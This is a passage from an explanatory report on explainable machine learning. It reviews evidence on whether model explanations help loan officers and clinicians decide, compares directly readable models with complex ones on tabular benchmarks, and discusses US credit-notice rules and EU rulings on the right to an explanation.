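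That kind of exactness is much weaker, because it applies to only one input. For example, if we hold one of the two factors in d² at 3, we get the linear formula 3d. This correctly gives 9 at d = 3, but its slope there is 3 instead of 6, and at d = 4 it gives 12 instead of 16. A formula like this would reproduce an applicant's current score exactly but give the wrong score if she paid off some debt.

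## Do explanations help the people who decide?

Explanations often make people more confident in their decisions, but the evidence that they improve those decisions is mixed. In two field experiments, loan evaluators did better when they could see a model's reasons. Explanations had no measurable effect on accuracy in a trial with fraud analysts and other reviewers. In a large online trial, people given fuller explanations missed more mistakes.

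These studies measure three different outcomes: understanding, trust and the quality of decisions. A loan officer understands the loan network if she can predict what it will do, for example that the applicant at (1, 0) would get the same score with no debt. She trusts it if she is willing to act on its scores. She decides better if, with its help, she approves more people who would repay and refuses more who would default. An officer who saw only the mimic based on the district code might trust the network more but understand it less.

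To show that explanations improve decisions, a trial needs a comparison group that sees the model's score without the explanation. Otherwise, the score alone might account for any improvement.

### Loan evaluators at work

The most realistic evidence comes from *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025), a two-stage field experiment on professional loan evaluators, run with a large Asian microloan company. The experiment varied how much information the evaluators had, whether they worked with the model, and whether its predictions came with explanations. Neither more information alone nor explanations alone helped the evaluators improve on the model's own decisions. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than when the model decided by itself, and gender gaps narrowed. According to the paper, the combination led evaluators to rethink cases and connect new facts with features they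 had overlooked.

This is plausible, because an explanation describes only how the model used its inputs. To improve on the model, an evaluator also has to notice something it missed. A lender can lower its default rate by refusing more good borrowers, so a lower rate doesn't prove that decisions were better. But Lu and Zhang report that predictions also became more accurate.

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, tested the effect of explanations more directly by showing evaluators the main factors behind the model's recommendations in some cases but not others. Lu described the results in an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Evaluators who saw the factors didn't disagree with the model much more often, but they chose better when to disagree, mostly overriding it when its reasons seemed inconsistent. They wrongly rejected fewer qualified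 borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted. The model was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases, and evaluators who disagreed too often made worse decisions.

Lu gave no figures in the interview, so it is hard to judge whether the gain would matter to a lender. He and Zhang worked on both experiments, so the results aren't independent. A reason that looks inconsistent also isn't always a mistake. A SHAP value can have a surprising sign because of the reference group, and an officer who overrode the model for that reason would be responding to an error it hadn't made.

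### Confidence without accuracy

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit. The team, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people. The cases came from five datasets: card payments, two sets of credit records, maternal health and income. Reviewers judged whether each case was a risk after seeing the model's score, the raw data, a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values and short written reasons. For comparison, they also judged some cases without an explanation.

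The trial compared eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in features that the calculation treats as unknown. The results are odds ratios, where the odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are compared with giving no explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation.

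| What replaces the unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from the whole range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values taken together from real cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
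| Values from a counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with particular scores | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but three versions raised the odds of higher confidence by about half. The version reviewers found clearest draws each feature separately, but it is more likely to generate people who couldn't exist than the version that takes the values together from real cases.

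The trial can't rule out a useful effect on accuracy. For the clearest version, the margin of error runs from an odds ratio of about 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers were right 80 per cent of the time without an explanation, they could be right 76 to 87 per cent of the time with this version. However, the eight ratios average about 0.95, so the results don't suggest that explanations help in general.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one should question it. Higher confidence with the same accuracy is a reason to worry about this bias, but it isn't direct evidence of it. They would need to show that reviewers followed wrong scores more often when they saw an explanation.

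Only five of the 37 reviewers were professional fraud analysts. They were no more accurate than the rest, but four of the five tables had nothing to do with fraud. The paper cites Jesus and colleagues (2021) and Amarasinghe and colleagues (2024) for the point that people often assume, without testing, that explanations are useful in practice.

The team also checked whether common technical measures of explanation quality predict what people think of an explanation. One measure is how quickly the model becomes uncertain as its top-ranked features are removed. No measure was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence. But every chart showed four features, so a more concentrated explanation didn't give reviewers less to read. Even so, a lender can't choose an explanation for its staff from these scores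 alone.

### Clinicians' trust and understanding

Several recent studies with clinicians measured trust and understanding instead of decisions. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 nurses and doctors about a neural network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The clinicians looked at five synthetic patients and ranked the features that worried them most. They then saw three local explanations of each prediction and could change their ranking after each explanation. One gave each feature's contribution, another was a counterfactual, and the third was a rule listing conditions sufficient for the warning.

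All three types of explanation increased the clinicians' self-reported trust and understanding and influenced which features they considered important. Contributions had the strongest effects, and nearly half of the clinicians preferred to see several types together.

The design may have favoured the contributions chart, which showed its own top five features plus any that appeared in the other two explanations, so it always contained at least as many features as either of them. A more serious limitation is that the network rated all five patients as high-risk, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high-risk. More trust is an improvement only when the model is right, and the study couldn't show whether seeing an explanation would also make clinicians trust a false alarm more.

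Other clinicians have expressed similar preferences. Most of the cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* thought SHAP was excellent for a quick overview, with counterfactuals available for uncertain cases. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians compared explanations of a model that predicts whether COVID-19 patients need hospital care. The paper acknowledges that ten people are too few to generalise from.

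Agreement between doctors and a model is also a poor measure of accuracy, because both can make the same mistake for the same reason. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study in which physicians agreed with a sepsis model in 87 per cent of cases. In 69 per cent, at least two of the features in LIME's explanation matched those the physicians had chosen beforehand, which suggests that the explanations looked reasonable to them.

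### Fuller explanations and missed errors

The clearest example of the three outcomes moving in different directions comes from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. For *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults online and asked them to imagine applying for credit. Each participant saw five decisions made with the help of an algorithm and had to accept or challenge each one, knowing that the algorithm could make mistakes. Three of the five decisions were wrongful refusals.

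The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four explanations. The simplest described all the data available to the algorithm without saying how it used them. Another showed which features mattered and in which direction. A third combined parts of both, and the fourth added the rule behind the decision. Because the algorithm was a small decision tree, this was its exact rule rather than an approximation.

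| Outcome | Data overview | Important features | Combination | Combination plus exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the most important feature | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |
| Judged decisions correctly, all five cases | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Caught incorrect input data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Caught overreliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
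| Caught failure to use a relevant feature | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were better at naming its most important feature and felt more confident, but they made worse judgements overall. Seeing the exact rule worsened judgements most. One wrongly refused applicant earned £180,000 and was using only 11 per cent of the available credit, but the decision tree was based only on debt collection accounts. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is sensible, and that errors are harder to spot when there is more to read.

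*Credit where credit is due* cites a similar result from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), who found that showing people more information about a model can make its mistakes harder to detect.

Every group in the trial received some explanation, so the results show that fuller explanations did worse than a data overview but can't show whether explanations did worse than none. Participants could also check only the data error for themselves. In the other two cases, "wrong" meant that the tree's prediction differed from the researchers' own, and a participant could reasonably think that a debt collection account was a good reason to refuse credit.

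The group with the data overview is unlikely to have done better simply by challenging every refusal. Doing so would have scored 80 per cent, but about 94 per cent of people in every group accepted the one justified refusal.

### Learning from a mimic

Mimics have had a smaller test. Tan and colleagues recruited 50 people, all of them doctoral students in technical subjects or graduates who had taken a machine-learning course. Each used one mimic of the network that predicts bike rentals to answer questions about demand. An additive mimic and a tree four levels deep used the same five features, while simpler versions used only two:

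| Task | Additive, five features | Tree, five features | Additive, two features | Tree, two features | Linear, two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the top two features in order | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% |
| Ranked all five features correctly | 45% | 0% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Calculated the effect of a change | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
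| Average time in minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 |

Curves were better for seeing patterns. Three-quarters of the people who saw the five-feature additive mimic described the morning and late-afternoon peaks in demand, but nobody who saw the tree did. Small trees and linear formulas were better for calculating the effect of a change. A set of overlapping rules did worst, since nobody who saw it could rank even the top two features.

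These differences rest on very few people. If 12 people used each five-feature mimic, the gap between 75 and 58 per cent amounts to two people. Tan and colleagues also took the correct ranking of features partly from the additive mimic's curves, which may have helped the people who were shown those curves.

Everyone who saw the linear mimic said that demand rises with the hour of the day. They had read the mimic correctly, but the network it imitates predicts peaks at rush hour. Someone can therefore get full marks on a test of how well they understand a mimic and still misunderstand the target model.

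Only the studies of local explanations involved professionals. The loan experiments also appear to have tested local explanations, because evaluators saw reasons for individual recommendations. Tan's participants read mimic models but had no decision to make, and none of the studies tested hidden-neuron analysis. A neuron's label or a probe's score describes the network, so a loan officer would have trouble applying it to an individual application.

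### Volunteers and simplified tasks

Many experiments use volunteers because professionals are expensive and busy. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) bases its task on 614 public loan records with eleven features. The researchers made the task "high-stakes" by paying a bonus for correct decisions. The bonus doesn't reproduce the consequences of a loan officer's mistake, which can cost the bank money or deny someone a loan.

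Volunteers also lack the experience that may have helped the microloan evaluators notice what the model missed, so a trial with volunteers could underestimate the benefit of explanations. It could also overestimate the benefit, because Belton's participants knew that the algorithm made mistakes, and it was wrong in three of their five cases. But an officer who sees hundreds of correct recommendations between errors may stop reading the explanations.

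When people see the model's advice can matter too. Participants in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) first judged each loan on their own, then saw the model's advice and could change their answer. A loan officer who sees the score first has no initial opinion to compare it with.

People may even avoid explanations if they have a financial incentive to do so. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans. When an explanation revealed that the model penalised women or non-white borrowers, they were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for predictions and avoided explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were purely financial or the borrower's demographics were hidden.

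### Explanations for developers and auditors

One response to these results is that explanations are mainly for the people who build and check models. A developer wants to find a leaked patient number or a faulty column, and can fix it once for every future case. The survey of clinical studies describes 112 clinicians and developers evaluating a system. The developers cared most about whether they could interpret the model, while the clinicians wanted its reasons to make medical sense, which caused tension over how useful SHAP was.

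Clinicians can also help with this kind of checking. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), six clinicians each compared SHAP charts from two prostate-cancer models for 36 patients and chose the chart that seemed to show the better prediction. The models performed about equally well but behaved differently, so performance figures alone were not enough to choose between them. Clinicians' preferences might be enough, provided the charts describe the models correctly and the more plausible model is also the safer one.

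This defence is reasonable, but developers have trouble with explanations too. Most participants in Krishna's study had no principled way to resolve disagreements between methods. Only a third of the technically trained people who used Tan's best mimic found the error in the data. Developers and auditors can at least test a suspicion by changing an input and running the model again, which a loan officer or doctor often can't do.

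The microloan experiments also suggest that explanations can help decision-makers who have other information to compare them with. A hospital or lender can test this on its own staff by showing explanations for some cases, hiding them for others, and comparing the decisions with what later happened. Asking staff whether they like the explanations would not be enough, since Belton's participants felt most confident with the explanations that made their judgements worse.

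## Would a directly readable model do as well?

A directly readable model often predicts about as well as a complex one when each column of the data has a clear meaning. In a 2025 benchmark, a readable additive model came within 0.01 of the best AUC on several credit, banking and hospital tasks. But complex models are more accurate on average across many kinds of tables, and the newest tabular foundation models have probably widened the gap.

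### Rudin's claim

Rudin proposes using a directly readable model instead of explaining a complex one. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict on structured data with meaningful features. On such data, she says, logistic regression and rule lists often perform about as well as deep networks, boosted trees and random forests, once the data is properly prepared. She has worked on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a black box.

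Her best-known example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short rule lists, produced this one from the Broward County data:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if they are 21 to 23 and have two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if they have more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
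- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, the list's true and false positive rates on that data are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs far more information about each defendant.

This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about complex models. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so a list that matches it may still predict less accurately than the best possible machine-learned model. Rudin cites separate studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well. Rearrest may also be so hard to predict that no model can do much better than a few rules.

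The list is easier to criticise, and a defence lawyer could quickly find two problems in it. It predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record. It also predicts arrest for a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record, which is hard to justify.

Rudin also argues that readable models help people improve their data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. But because her team could interpret the results, it found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Fixing these improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark of fixed tables can't measure that benefit.

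### Rule lists and scorecards

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, each extra rule has to correct at least 1 per cent of the cases.

Suppose the loan network refuses exactly the applicants who would default, and applicants are spread evenly over the range. A list with one rule could approve anyone whose debt d and missed payments m are both at most 1, and refuse everyone else. It would be wrong about 12.5 per cent of applicants. A list with two rules could approve anyone with d up to 1.1 and m up to 0.7, then anyone with d up to 0.4 and m up to 1.6, and refuse the rest. It would be wrong about 7 per cent. The second rule is worth having if λ is 0.01 but not if λ is 0.1.

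Older algorithms add one condition at a time and then prune. Rudin says they might use 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS instead uses theorems to rule out most of the possible lists without checking them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

A scorecard gives whole-number points for each feature and adds them up. Criminologists had one for parole by 1928, and doctors have developed hundreds. Rudin says that the obvious way to make one, rounding the weights of a logistic regression, tends to lose accuracy. RiskSLIM, another algorithm from her group, searches for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that fit the outcomes well, with a penalty for each feature used. Scorecards suit the loan network better than rule lists do. Giving one point per unit of debt and one per unit of missed payments, and refusing anyone with more than 1.5 points, would be wrong about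 only 3 per cent of applicants.

These searches are hard to compute, and Rudin concedes that many organisations have nobody trained to build directly readable models. She thinks avoiding a flawed model is worth the effort.

### Additive models with pairs

An additive model can also learn from the true outcomes instead of a complex model's scores. Its curves are then the model itself, so there is no need to check how faithfully they describe another model.

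The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from very small decision trees, each of which uses one feature. Boosting adds these trees one feature at a time, cycling through the features many times, and the sum of a feature's trees is its curve. The EBM then ranks pairs of features by how much they would reduce the remaining error and adds the top few as surfaces, which a reader can view as heat maps.

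A neural additive model uses a small neural network for each curve. Because each network has a single input, anyone can plot its output without looking inside. Foundation models can also help build additive models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses them to choose which pairs of features to include, while GAMformer, described in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), produces all the curves in one pass.

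The loan network has only two features, so a single pair term can reproduce it exactly. Real data might contain an interaction among three features, such as a drug that is dangerous only for older patients with weak kidneys, and pair terms can only approximate that.

### How large is the gap?

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 tables selected by hand from 1,053. The models included an EBM with pairs and a linear model (logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes). Six of the tables show the range of results. Better models have a higher AUC, a lower RMSE and a lower log loss (a measure that penalizes confident mistakes).

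| Task | Rows | Measure | Linear | EBM | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious debt problems | 150,000 | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Good or bad customers | 1,723 | AUC | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.746 |
| Hospital readmission | 71,518 | AUC | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 10,000 | AUC | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.874 |
| Complications of a heart attack | 1,699 | Log loss | 0.589 | 0.445 | 0.430 |
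| Activity of drug molecules | 5,742 | RMSE | 0.937 | 0.853 | 0.734 |

On the debt data, the gap of 0.002 means that out of 1,000 pairs of one borrower who got into trouble and one who didn't, the best model ranks two more correctly than the EBM. It ranks 26 more correctly than the linear model. Rudin's claim holds up well here for additive models and poorly for logistic regression. However, Erickson and colleagues did no extra feature engineering. A skilled analyst could probably improve the linear model by adding better features, though the same features might also help the complex models.

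The result is different for the molecules, where the EBM's error is 16 per cent higher than the best model's. The table has about 1,000 columns, each recording whether certain chemical fragments are present. A single column means little, so the result is consistent with Rudin's claim, but it shows how much the claim depends on the condition that features are meaningful.

Over all 51 tables, the EBM is clearly behind the top model. Erickson and colleagues rate models by Elo, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about 91 per cent of the time. The top model, a neural network called RealMLP, scored 1,569, the EBM 1,292 and the linear model 919. RealMLP should beat the EBM on about 83 per cent of tables, and the EBM should beat the linear model on about 90 per cent. Elo does not measure the size of a win, so winning by 0.002 counts as much as winning by 0.1.

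The EBM's results may slightly overstate its performance. In a few runs, it continued past the one-hour limit that stopped other models. The figures also come from averages of many EBMs. Averaging their log-odds would give a single set of curves, but averaging their probabilities would not, making the result harder to read. This makes little difference on the debt data, where an EBM with default settings, itself an average of eight, still reached 0.864.

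### Newer models and harder tables

Complex models have improved since then. *TabPFN-2.5* outperformed the other methods on TabArena's tables with up to 10,000 rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports an Elo of 1,866 for the current model on all 51 tables, compared with 1,404 for LightGBM, a tuned set of boosted trees. The model's lead over LightGBM is larger on tables with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows than on smaller ones.

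Prior Labs doesn't list an EBM, and Elo scores from different years aren't comparable, so the gap for readable models has to be estimated. In 2025, the best model for each table had an error 8.3 per cent lower than LightGBM's on average, and 14.4 per cent lower than the EBM's. By September 2026, the gap with LightGBM had grown to 16.4 per cent. If the ratio between the EBM's error and LightGBM's stayed the same, the gap with the EBM would now be about 22 per cent. That is large enough to matter, since it would raise an AUC of 0.86 to about 0.89. But the average may exaggerate the typical gap because, as Prior Labs points out, tiny differences become large percentages when every model is nearly perfect. One of its two examples is a table about company bankruptcy.

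Several of TabArena's creators also helped build TabPFN-3.5. Their code and data are public, but an independent comparison that includes additive models would be more convincing.

TabArena also splits its tables at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. But a lender has to score next year's applicants, and a hospital may buy a model developed at another hospital. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 tables, some of which test models on later dates or on unseen groups such as a new hospital. The open foundation models did best on small tables with random splits. Conventional trees and neural networks still beat them on unseen groups and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed these gaps, and *FTFM* (2026) reports that another new foundation model came first of 29 methods on the classification tables it covered. BeyondArena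 includes a linear baseline but no EBM, so it doesn't show how well additive models perform when the population changes.

The best readable model depends on the task and the data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable models on 216 tables. For predicting numbers, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, usually did best. For classification, which includes most loan and bail decisions, the ranking changed from one table to the next. A lender that tries only one readable model and finds it inaccurate therefore hasn't shown that it needs a complex one.

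### When accuracy is worth more

Small gains in accuracy can matter a lot in a large system. Suppose 500 patients a year deteriorate in a hospital. If a complex model catches 80 per cent of them and a readable one catches 78 per cent with the same number of alarms, the readable model misses ten more patients. Being able to read the model justifies that loss only if it prevents other mistakes, which it might if staff notice a faulty column of data or know when to overrule a score. AUCs alone don't show which effect is larger.

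*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) favours the complex model. In its experiments, the black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model of smooth curves. Predictors built from explanations of the black box were nearly as accurate, so the paper concludes that a black box with explanations sacrifices little. The accuracy of these predictors measures how much predictive information the explanations contain but, as with any mimic, doesn't establish which features the black box uses. The paper also acknowledges that a method could score well with an explanation spread over forty features, which would be useless to a practitioner.

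Readable models are at a disadvantage when outcomes depend on many features acting together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says additive models lose accuracy on such data, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. They are also of little use when the columns are pixels or codes that nobody can interpret, because a curve showing a column's effect doesn't help a reader who can't tell what the column means. Rudin excludes such data from her main claim, but thinks designers can build interpretability into image models too. She describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, with about the same accuracy as the black-box models they were based on.

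Additive models can also become too large to read. One for the pneumonia data would have 46 curves before adding any pairs. Each curve is exact, but Rudin cites research suggesting that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. A patient's doctor would have less to read, because she needs only that patient's value on each curve. Even a small model does not guarantee good judgement. In Belton's credit experiment, the people who saw the exact rule missed the most errors.

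### Many equally good models

Rudin offers a reason why accurate, readable models should be common. What she calls the Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as accurate on a given table as the best model anyone can find, say within one percentage point. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines often perform similarly on the same data despite their very different forms, which suggests that the set is often large and varied. Such a set is likely to include a model simple enough to read.

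The last step is a conjecture, as Rudin acknowledges. A set can contain millions of models without containing a simple one if the outcome depends on a complicated interaction. The argument is also more convincing for small tables. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of 70 per cent, chance moves the result by about 1.4 points (one standard error), so a readable model that scores half a point lower may not actually be worse. With 100,000 cases, chance moves the result by only 0.14 points, so a half-point difference is a real loss.

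If many models are equally accurate, a lender can choose the one its staff understand. But those models may give different results for the same applicant. Someone refused a loan under the readable model might have got it under another, and could reasonably ask why the lender chose the model it did. Using a complex model wouldn't avoid this problem, because it is also one choice among many.

### Local distillation

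Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026) propose a compromise in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*. They use a complex model, the teacher, to help fit a separate linear formula for each new case, and that formula makes the prediction.

The method first compares the teacher with a single linear model for everyone. The ratio of their squared errors, μ, measures how much better the teacher is. If the teacher is no better, the method just uses the linear model. Otherwise it gives each training case j a weight Sⱼ that is larger the closer the teacher's prediction for that case is to its prediction for the new one. The weights add up to 1. It then finds the formula that minimises

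Σ Sⱼ × (true outcome − formula)² + (μ / √n) × (teacher's prediction − formula)² + penalty

The sum runs over the training cases. The second term applies to the new case and pulls the formula towards the teacher's prediction, and the penalty keeps the formula short. The effective number of similar cases, n, is 1 / Σ Sⱼ².

Two cases can count as similar even if their features differ. With the loan network as the teacher, applicants at (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) both score −0.6, so each would get the largest possible weight in the other's formula. Craig and colleagues prefer this measure of similarity to comparing features directly, which works badly when there are many features.

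They tested the method on the fuel economy of cars, using 235 cars for training and TabPFN as the teacher:

| Model | Squared error on test cars |
|---|---|
| One linear model for all cars | 10.81 |
| Local distillation | 5.59 |
| TabPFN | 5.25 |

The local formulas captured 94 per cent of TabPFN's improvement over the single linear model. For a typical car, μ was 2.03 and n was 141, so TabPFN's prediction counted only about 0.17 times as much as all the real cars together. The local formulas also showed that the number of cylinders helped to predict fuel economy for the least efficient cars but not for the most efficient ones, whereas the single linear model left it out. These results come from one small data set, but Craig and colleagues report that the method nearly matched its teacher model across 17 data sets.

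LIME's linear formula only imitates the complex model, which still makes the decision. In local distillation, the formula is fitted mainly to the real outcomes of cases, and its result is the decision even when TabPFN's prediction differs. Its coefficients therefore show exactly how the features add up to the prediction, but they don't explain how TabPFN works.

However, TabPFN influences which past cases count in the formula, and nobody can read why it treats two people as similar. If an applicant pays off some debt, TabPFN's prediction for her may change, which changes the weights and gives her a new formula. The debt coefficient in her old formula may then be a poor guide to her new score, so she would still need to ask the lender to rerun the whole method.

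The teacher can also use features that the formula leaves out. Craig and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a teacher that uses medical images could improve a formula based on a few clinical measurements. In lending, it could hide the influence of a feature such as the district code r. If the teacher used r, the code would affect an applicant's formula through both the weights and the pull towards the teacher's prediction, even though r had no coefficient. To rule this out, an auditor would have to check the teacher's inputs as well as the formula.

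## Which method can meet the demands of lenders, hospitals and courts?

No single method meets every demand, because applicants, bank validators, hospitals and outside auditors want different things and have different access to the model. US and EU credit rules both require an explanation based on what the lender actually used. An approximation can meet that standard only if it describes the model accurately, so someone has to check it against the model first. Counterfactuals suit refused applicants because they come from the model itself rather than a copy. An auditor who has only old scores and outcomes has to rely on a mimic model and accept weaker conclusions.

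### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to a written statement of specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit, closes their account, worsens its terms or declines to raise their limit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". Telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the regulation's official interpretations, the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

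These rules require the lender to name the principal factors that counted against the applicant, but not to explain how or why they did. The lender must include a principal factor even if it has no obvious connection to repayment, such as the age of a car. It also can't tick the closest item on a sample form if that item isn't the real reason.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to complex models in a 2022 circular (Federal Register, 2022). It concluded that lenders can't use models that prevent them from giving accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own models is no defence. In a footnote, the bureau noted that post-hoc explanations, which are computed for a finished model by methods such as LIME and SHAP, only approximate the model. It said that lenders must be able to validate these explanations, "which may not be possible with less interpretable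 models".

The CFPB withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, together with *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), which dealt with sample forms, according to the bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The bureau said that it might reissue some of the withdrawn items, according to *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a newsletter from the law firm WBK. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, however, not from the guidance, which stated that it imposed no legal requirements of its own. The withdrawal removed the bureau's published view on validating approximations, but a court could reach the same view from the word "accurately".

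A notice based on the mimic that uses the district code would be inaccurate, however closely the mimic's scores match the network's, because the code is not one of the network's inputs.

It is harder to say which reason is the principal one. Suppose the lender refuses the applicant with d = 0.5 and m = 1.5. Here are her SHAP values compared with two people the lender approved, both of whom scored −1:

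| Approved applicant used as the reference | SHAP value for debt | SHAP value for missed payments | Principal reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1.5 | Missed payments |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | Debt |

Both calculations are exact and include only factors that the network uses, yet they lead to different notices. A readable model wouldn't fully solve this problem. If a scorecard gives one point per unit of debt and one per unit of missed payments, anyone can see what counts. But the applicant scores one point more than the first reference, all from missed payments, and one point more than the second, with half a point from each factor. A lender should therefore choose its reference group before it sends any notices and use the same group for everyone.

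The bureau's footnote was probably too pessimistic about validation, because a lender can rerun its own model. It can replace each factor in turn with its reference value and record how far the score falls. The factors whose replacement lowers the score most should appear in the notice. With 20 factors, this takes 20 extra runs per applicant.

In this test, the lender should look at the score rather than the decision. An applicant at (1.6, 1.6) scores 2.8. Cutting her debt to 0.5 lowers the score to 0.6, and cutting her missed payments to 0.5 instead lowers it to 1.2. The lender would still refuse her in both cases, although both factors count heavily against her. The test can also fail if either of two factors is enough to produce a high score, since removing one leaves the other in place. If no single change lowers the score, the lender should try changing two factors at a time.

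### The European right to an explanation

The leading European ruling on explaining credit scores is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets allowed it to tell her no more than it already had.

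An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that a person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and the company has to explain the calculation even if it is complex.

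Most explanation methods have difficulty meeting these demands together. "Actually applied" appears to rule out describing a different procedure, so high fidelity alone wouldn't make a mimic acceptable. Exact regional formulas describe the procedure the network uses, but a real network can have thousands of them. The lender would also have to put the applicant's formula into words, even though 2d + m − 2 has only three terms.

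The Court suggested a simpler answer for profiling like CK's, saying that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. So a counterfactual might be enough, such as telling the loan applicant that the lender would have approved her with debt of 0.25.

A counterfactual doesn't show all the data the system used, though. If the system also read her address, but no change of address would have reversed the decision, the counterfactual wouldn't mention the address. The lender should therefore add a list of the data used. The Court also left the final judgement to the national court, so a lender can't assume that a counterfactual will always be enough.

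The Court held that a company can't simply refuse disclosure by citing trade secrets, but must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then balances the competing interests. This affects the choice of method, because an authority with the model's weights could calculate exact formulas or test the model directly, even if the applicant never sees it.

Whoever supplies an explanation can shape it to mislead, so an independent check is valuable. Even before examining the model, a reviewer can ask whether the explanation leads to the decision the person received. CK's case shows that this basic check can help. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good. But the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna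 court saw clear indications that the information was wrong, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company would have to explain any such difference.

### Article 86 and its uncertain start

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but in many banks a loan officer sees a score and then decides. Article 86 of the AI Act is aimed at such cases, since it applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers the systems in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

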